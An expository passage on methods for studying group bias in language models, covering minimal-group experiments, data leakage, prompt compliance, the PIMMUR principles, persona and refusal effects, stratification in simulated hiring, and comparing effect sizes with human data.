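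Experiments on people often predict models' outputs in other fields too. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine laboratory studies of business decisions with language models. Qwen-72B reproduced seven, but the smaller Qwen-7B failed on six. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) criticizes replacing participants with models, but accepts that some research finds a match between their answers. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) treats describing what a system does as a legitimate goal, separate from explaining why it does it.

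The strongest argument on the other side is that a test measures an attribute only if the system has that attribute and changes in it cause changes in the score (Lin, *From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025). Lin gives the example of telling a model that everyone agrees with some claim and then asking for its view. This may make words of agreement more probable without engaging any need for status or belonging. The prompt "You are in Group Blue" could work the same way.

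The cause matters because two causes that produce the same output in one test can produce different outputs in the next. If a model's bias came from a desire for its group to compare well, mistreatment by a rival group should make the model favour its own group more. Mistreatment had no general effect in Chen's societies, so a prediction based on the theory alone would have been wrong.

A correct prediction from the theory is enough to justify an audit, provided the auditor tests the situation of interest, but it is not a reason to expect the theory's other predictions to hold. Lin recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records, such as a gap in points, and using the human term only when researchers have shown that the measure reflects the same thing in people and models.

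### Where the rival explanations differ

Role-play can explain much of what models write under a persona, and the ordinary uses of "we" and "they" can explain some of the difference in tone between "we" sentences and "they" sentences. Neither explains much of the bias between groups defined by an arbitrary colour. Three other explanations could account for that bias, and each makes some predictions that social identity theory does not.

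| Explanation | Labels visible, purpose disguised | Own group seen favouring the other side | Decider belongs to no group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social identity | Bias remains | Agent resists, if it wants its group to compare well | No ingroup to favour |
| Data leakage | Bias fades if the model no longer recognises the experiment | Agent still favours its own group | Bias only if a known experiment reports one |
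| Compliance with the prompt | Bias fades without the hint | Agent follows whatever the prompt seems to want | Bias only if the prompt hints at one |
| Limited experience | Bias only after feedback | Agent favours the group with the better record | Bias that varies from run to run |

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when researchers test a model on material that was in its training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this concern about a study in which pairs of agents chose names, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Whole populations settled on one name, which the original researchers interpreted as a convention emerging without central direction.

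Barrie and Törnberg gave the description of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly answered that the best move after a match was to repeat it. They predicted how the game would end less well. Researchers cannot tell from the record of a game whether an agent behaves like a person or reproduces what its training data contains about people, because both would leave the same record. Disguising the task is unlikely to help while its structure stays recognisable. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would then need a new finding about people to compare the agents' behaviour with.

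The original researchers, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that an agent can know that such games converge without knowing which name will win. In their experiments, a small committed minority could overturn an established name, and populations of Llama 3.1 70B sometimes abandoned one without such a minority. The models they questioned also answered as if they were facing a single opponent. If agents had simply kept repeating their first successful choice, different pairs would have stayed stuck on different names.

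This reply works for the naming game but not for the basic minimal group experiment, which has one famous result. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. In their informal trials, most models' outputs cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Chen's reversed history is the better reply for minimal groups, because agents given that history favoured the outgroup, contrary to the textbook result.

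That reply doesn't rule out a weaker form of leakage, in which a model picks up a habit from reports of an experiment without recognising the experiment itself. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people did even when the reports clearly gave no information about what those people preferred. They conclude that papers about biases can become "self-fulfilling prophecies" for models. The label effect in agents with no history could have arisen this way.

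One way to test whether a model's group bias comes from recalling Tajfel's experiments is to use a model trained on no text about them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) suggests models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B. If a model whose training text stopped in 1950 favoured its assigned group, it could not be recalling experiments from 1971. It could still be imitating people, because its training text would include many accounts of people taking sides.

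Barrie and Törnberg note that studies of people have the same problem, since economics students reach the predicted outcome of coordination games more often than others do. Psychologists, though, can recruit participants who have not studied economics.

### Compliance with the apparent purpose of the prompt

A model might also favour its group because the prompt seems to ask for that. Gerard and Hoyt made the same objection to Tajfel's booklets. *The PIMMUR Principles* treats it as one of several threats to simulations of social behaviour, and its name is an acronym of six requirements:

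- Profile: the agents differ in background, personality or values.
- Interaction: agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures supplied by the researcher.
- Memory: agents carry information from one round to the next.
- Minimal control: the prompt does not steer agents towards the expected result.
- Unawareness: the model cannot tell what the experiment is testing.
- Realism: researchers check claims about human behaviour against data on people, not only against a theoretical model.

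The September 2026 version applies these six principles to 576 studies from 350 papers. It found that 91.1 per cent broke at least one principle and only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six. When six recent models were given the studies' instructions, they identified what was being tested in 65.2 per cent of cases. Conformity studies were especially poor at hiding their purpose, and only 15.6 per cent did so. The models also classified 50.6 per cent of prompts as steering the agents.

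The figure for steering is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28 per cent of the studies on minimal control, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73 per cent. The models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall failure rate is also weaker evidence against the studies than it appears, because the principles are strict. For example, a single allocation between Blue and Gold fails the memory principle because it has only one round.

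A model may also recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour, so the five experiments that the researchers repeated are better evidence. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents that believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. A reported herd effect also shrank when agents had to learn their peers' opinions through discussion. However, the pattern of friendships in a growing network remained after the redesign.

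Another of the five tested balance theory, which says that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. The proportion of balanced relationships fell from 61 to 34 per cent when agents had to work out from conversation who was friends with whom. The researchers attribute most of the fall to the agents no longer recognising the theory. But the agents were also no longer told the relationships clearly and, as with hidden group labels, someone who doesn't know which people are enemies cannot avoid befriending both.

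These results show that prompts can create the effects researchers then report. For minimal groups, Chen found that deleting one sentence from the free allocation task made all-or-nothing splits much rarer. Compliance therefore explains part of the label effect, though most models still showed some bias when giving was costly.

*The PIMMUR Principles* applies its principles to claims about human society and explicitly exempts studies concerned only with how a collection of machines behaves. A developer whose agents encounter group labels in their work needs to know how the agents respond to those labels, even if the agents are following a hint.

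### Experiments that do not carry over

In an August 2026 preprint, Bose tried to separate leakage from compliance by varying the prompts. Each prompt either named the psychology experiment or presented an ordinary task, and used either the textbook material or invented material with the same structure. If the model is recalling a particular experiment, which would be leakage, the effect should shrink when the material is new. The effect should depend on whether the prompt names the experiment if the model is complying with what the prompt asks.

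No single explanation fitted all five experiments. gpt-oss-120B conformed only when the prompt named Asch's experiment. It also showed framing, the tendency to prefer a sure option when a choice describes gains and a gamble when it describes the same outcomes as losses. Framing was stronger with invented stories (0.79) than with the textbook one (0.62), which recall of the textbook figure cannot explain. Bose found no sunk cost effect: earlier spending never made the model more likely to continue a failing project. The training data surely described that bias too, so training on descriptions of an effect is not enough to reproduce it.

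In the minimal group task, the model refused to divide the points more often in some conditions than in others. The table shows the refusals as percentages, with 160 trials in each cell.

| Basis of the groups | Prompt names the study | No persona | Agreeable persona | Disagreeable persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting preference | No | 14.4 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| Painting preference | Yes | 23.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
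| Coin toss | No | 19.4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Coin toss | Yes | 10.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

When the prompt named the study and the model did divide the points, it modestly favoured its own group. With no persona or an agreeable one, Bose's index (the ingroup's lead divided by the total points) was between 0.22 and 0.25 for painting groups, roughly a 61 to 39 split, and between 0.13 and 0.15 for groups assigned by coin toss. The effect may have been larger for painting groups because the model recalled Tajfel's experiment, or because people who like the same painter share a taste and the model favoured similarity.

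The refusals make even these figures uncertain. If the model would have split the points evenly in the 23.8 per cent of trials it refused, an index of 0.22 would fall to 0.17. If it refused mainly when it would have been most biased, the true index would be higher than 0.22.

Each persona was one sentence long. The disagreeable one described someone "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others". This persona removed conformity, reduced the favouritism index to 0.08 and reversed the framing effect, from 0.62 to −0.32. A change in suggestibility alone would not produce all three effects. However, an agent told that it is comfortable disagreeing may stop conforming because it is following an instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence about personality.

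Bose describes three ways in which an experiment on people can fail when researchers give it to a model. In persona dominance, the persona determines the outcome, so the experiment has no effect. Agreeable agents always granted a costly request and disagreeable ones almost never did, whether or not the other agent had first done them a favour. In population collapse, repeated runs of one model stand in for a varied population. This reversed the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preference. The runs were so alike that the model underestimated how much they agreed. In safety selection, refusals remove a larger share of answers from some conditions than from others, as in the minimal group task.

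Of the three failures, safety selection is the most serious for minimal group studies, because a change of persona could appear to change favouritism when it has changed only which trials the model answers. Researchers can deal with this by reporting refusals for every condition. Dealing with the other two failures requires a different study design.

### Learning from limited experience

A model can also form a group bias without belonging to any group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models act as hiring consultants in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, a model filled a job by choosing among four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It gained a point if the hire succeeded. The model wasn't told that every applicant had a 90 per cent chance of success in every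 job.

The jobs fell into four classes, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. For each group, Wu and colleagues calculated how unevenly its hires were spread over the classes:

stratification index = 2 − H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group's hires in each class. The published index averages the result over groups and runs. A group spread evenly across the classes scores 0, and a group hired for only one class scores 2. A group with seven of its ten hires in one class and one in each of the others scores 0.64. With nine in one class and one in another, it scores 1.53.

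| Decider | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning first | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the models explored too little. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the model keeps choosing Tufas for similar jobs and never learns that a Weki would do as well. With a 90 per cent success rate, almost any first choice looks good. The habit doesn't lower the model's average score, since every strategy earns an average of 36 points.

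Social identity theory does not predict this bias, because the decider has no ingroup. Leakage does not explain it well either, since a group assigned to be doctors in one run could be janitors in another. The assignments varied between runs about as much for the models as for people. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent when it answered directly, so in that case some of the pattern may have come from the names or their order.

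Newer and larger models, which usually do better on standard bias tests, sorted the groups more sharply than older ones. Telling models to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a bonus that shrank each time the model hired from the same group for the same class of job. It reduced sorting to below the level of random assignment in almost all the models, though not Gemini. This result is useful to a developer but is weak evidence about the cause of the sorting, because the bonus directly rewarded variety.

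A better test of the explanation was to lower the chance of success to 10 per cent, which gives a model more reason to explore. Stratification fell, but unevenly. Llama 4 Maverick's index was 0.31 when it reasoned first and still 1.23 when it answered directly. Too little exploration therefore seems to cause much of the stratification, but not all of it.

This explanation covers biases that develop from experience. It may help explain why Chen's agents generalized from what they had seen of a few members to strangers with the same label. It cannot explain the label effect in an agent that has no history and receives no feedback. The remaining explanations for those cases are some form of self-categorization, a habit learned from text, or a response to the prompt.

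### What counts as a participant

A researcher can run the same prompt a thousand times, but Lin warns against analysing the results as if a thousand people had answered. Even if the runs are independent draws from the model's possible answers, they all come from the same network and the same training. They give a precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt and almost no information about other models.

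The label effect can differ greatly between models. In Chen's free task, it was 9.57 points on GPT-5.6 Terra and zero on GPT-6 Astra. Running either model more times would not have revealed the other's result.

The same problem applies to wording. Suppose a thousand runs of one prompt give an average favouritism of 4.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.12 points either side of the average. If the researcher instead spreads the runs over four wordings, whose averages are 2, 4, 5 and 7, the overall average is still 4.5. But a claim about wordings in general would rest on only four observations, so the interval would run from about 1.2 to 7.8. These numbers are invented, but Chen's label effects also varied by several points between wordings.

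What counts as a participant depends on the claim. For a claim about one model and one prompt, each run can be a participant. For a claim about interacting agents, the participant is the whole society of agents, as in Chen's analysis, because the agents influence one another. For a claim about language models in general, each model is a participant. Lin advises treating comparisons among very few models as descriptions of those models only.

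*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not independent of one another. The fifteen models in Chen's main sample, all from one company, vary much less than fifteen randomly chosen people would. A single model is still enough to show that a bias can occur, which is often sufficient for an audit.

### Comparing effect sizes with people

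Psychologists often report an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Among people, the spread reflects how much individuals differ, but among runs of one model it reflects randomness in how the model picks words, which the researcher can reduce by lowering a setting called temperature. A gap of 1 point is 0.5 standard deviations if the spread is 2 points and 5 standard deviations if the spread is 0.2. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that this calculation overestimated effects at low temperatures, where answers hardly varied.

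The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compared simulations by Claude Opus 5.5 with real participants in five studies. Simulations based on interviews, surveys or personas ranked the effects much as people's answers did, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94, but the typical simulated effect was about five to six times too large. With only demographic details, the typical effect was about eight times too large and the correlation fell to 0.05.

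Standardising a comparison can reverse its result. In the study by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o agents with detailed life stories had a smaller partisan gap than real people when rating Democrats, but the agents' answers also varied less. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is 3.7 for the agents and 2.2 for the people, so the agents seem more partisan.

Reporting the raw gap solves this problem, but Lin requires evidence that a score means the same thing for people and models before anyone compares their averages. Tajfel's boys handed out real money, whereas GPT-4 could not spend the points it gave up in Leng and Yuan's games. Their results support the claim that GPT-4's bias was in the same direction as people's, but not that it was stronger.
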